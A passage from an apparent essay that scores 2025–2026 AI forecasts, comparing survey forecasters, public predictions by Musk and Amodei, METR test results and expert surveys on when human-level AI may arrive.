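The forecasters were almost exactly right about two of the five tests, too cautious about two and too optimistic about one. On software issues, where the best score was already about 72%, progress was a little over half of what they expected. In comments, some had argued that companies would train their models specifically for this test. On hacking, some had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores because they would attract scrutiny.

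The biggest errors were on questions other than test results. Revenue was nearly twice the forecast, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. But even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have been too low, at $19.2 billion. The forecast for public concern was about three times too high.

Forecasters also underestimated the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for these threats from medium to high, and it did.

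Public predictions about the same year were less accurate. Of the 11 that jessicata scored, eight overestimated AI progress. One person predicted a score of 75% on a very hard general exam, where the best model reached 37.2%, and another expected an AI agent to replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Only one prediction, jessicata's own, underestimated progress.

This supports AI Impacts' view. The survey's respondents expected human-level AI almost as early as the company leaders do, yet they did not consistently overestimate progress in their forecasts for 2025. The comparison is loose, because the two groups predicted different things. jessicata also warns of a selection effect, since people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI.

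Forecasting one year accurately does not show that someone's date for human-level AI is right. Respondents who expected it by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. People can also agree about AI test scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose dates differ largely because Erdil thinks such tests are a poor guide to how close human-level AI is.

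### Scoring Musk and Amodei

Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to exceed any single human by the end of 2025, but it did not. jessicata called a similar remark of his "mostly false", noting that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. He then moved the date to 2026 "for sure", and that year ends in less than four weeks. He defined this AI as smarter than any human at anything, and November's results rule that out for the models METR tested. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

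Amodei forecast AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, so there is another year before the forecast can be fully judged. AI has already met that standard in mathematics and much of programming, where few people could match the results described above. It has not met it in work that depends on judgement, and "almost all things" presumably also includes some physical tasks.

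AI also performs much worse in real work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-based estimates of the longest tasks AI can complete with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own jobs. At 80% reliability, the estimated task length was 33 times the length found in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length found in Google's.

One of Amodei's shorter-term forecasts has failed. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. jessicata judged the forecast false "in the relevant sense", although commenters disagreed about whether he meant lines of code or useful work.

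### Milestones and human-level AI

None of these successes amounts to human-level AI as the main sources define it.

| Source | What AI must do | Date | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 | No |
| LEAP, 2026 | Outperform strong professionals on most tasks in every non-physical job, at limited cost | 2050 | No |
| Musk | Be smarter than any human at anything | 2026 | No |
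| Amodei | Be better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | Only in some fields |

Designing useful tests is part of an AI researcher's job, so METR's November result is evidence that AI has met neither LEAP's definition nor Musk's. Cost may also keep AI from meeting LEAP's definition, which allows no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. An OpenAI researcher told Quanta Magazine that the computing for the fluid-flow proof cost several million dollars.

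An AI system reaching eight hours on METR's measure would not settle the matter either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. The human times come from people new to each task, who work more slowly than an employee who knows the project. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that are hard to score.

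Whether a forecast looks too fast or too slow can depend on what is measured. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and then improving very quickly. Naam finds that it overstated the length of real tasks at OpenAI and Google by a factor of more than 100. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers progress several months ahead of the scenario, because METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both can be right, since Naam measures how much work AI can do and Mowshowitz looks at how fast it is improving.

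### Should readers trust surveys more?

AI Impacts' advice is best supported as a warning about striking public predictions. The early statements proved wrong sooner, and by a wider margin, than the poll answers, and most public predictions about 2025 overestimated progress. But a survey's date is not a neutral standard, because in 2026 the LEAP experts underestimated progress in both mathematics and software, the two areas where results are easiest to check.

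The choice of survey also matters. The 421 forecasters gave early dates for human-level AI, and their predictions for 2025 were fairly accurate, so a survey doesn't need late dates to be accurate.

A reader could instead adjust the leaders' dates for how late their past predictions have been. Todd estimates that progress company leaders expected within six months took up to three times as long. In January 2025, Amodei gave a forecast of at most three years, and tripling that gives the start of 2034. That is still 16 years before the LEAP experts' median, though errors over six months may be a poor guide to errors over several years.

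The leaders' median is 2028 and the experts' is 2050, so the leaders will have been closer if human-level AI arrives before 2039, and the experts if it arrives later. The experts' answers imply about a 20% chance that it arrives by 2039. Their misses in 2026 are a reason to raise that figure, but how much depends on whether AI's progress on problems with checkable answers carries over to the rest of people's work.
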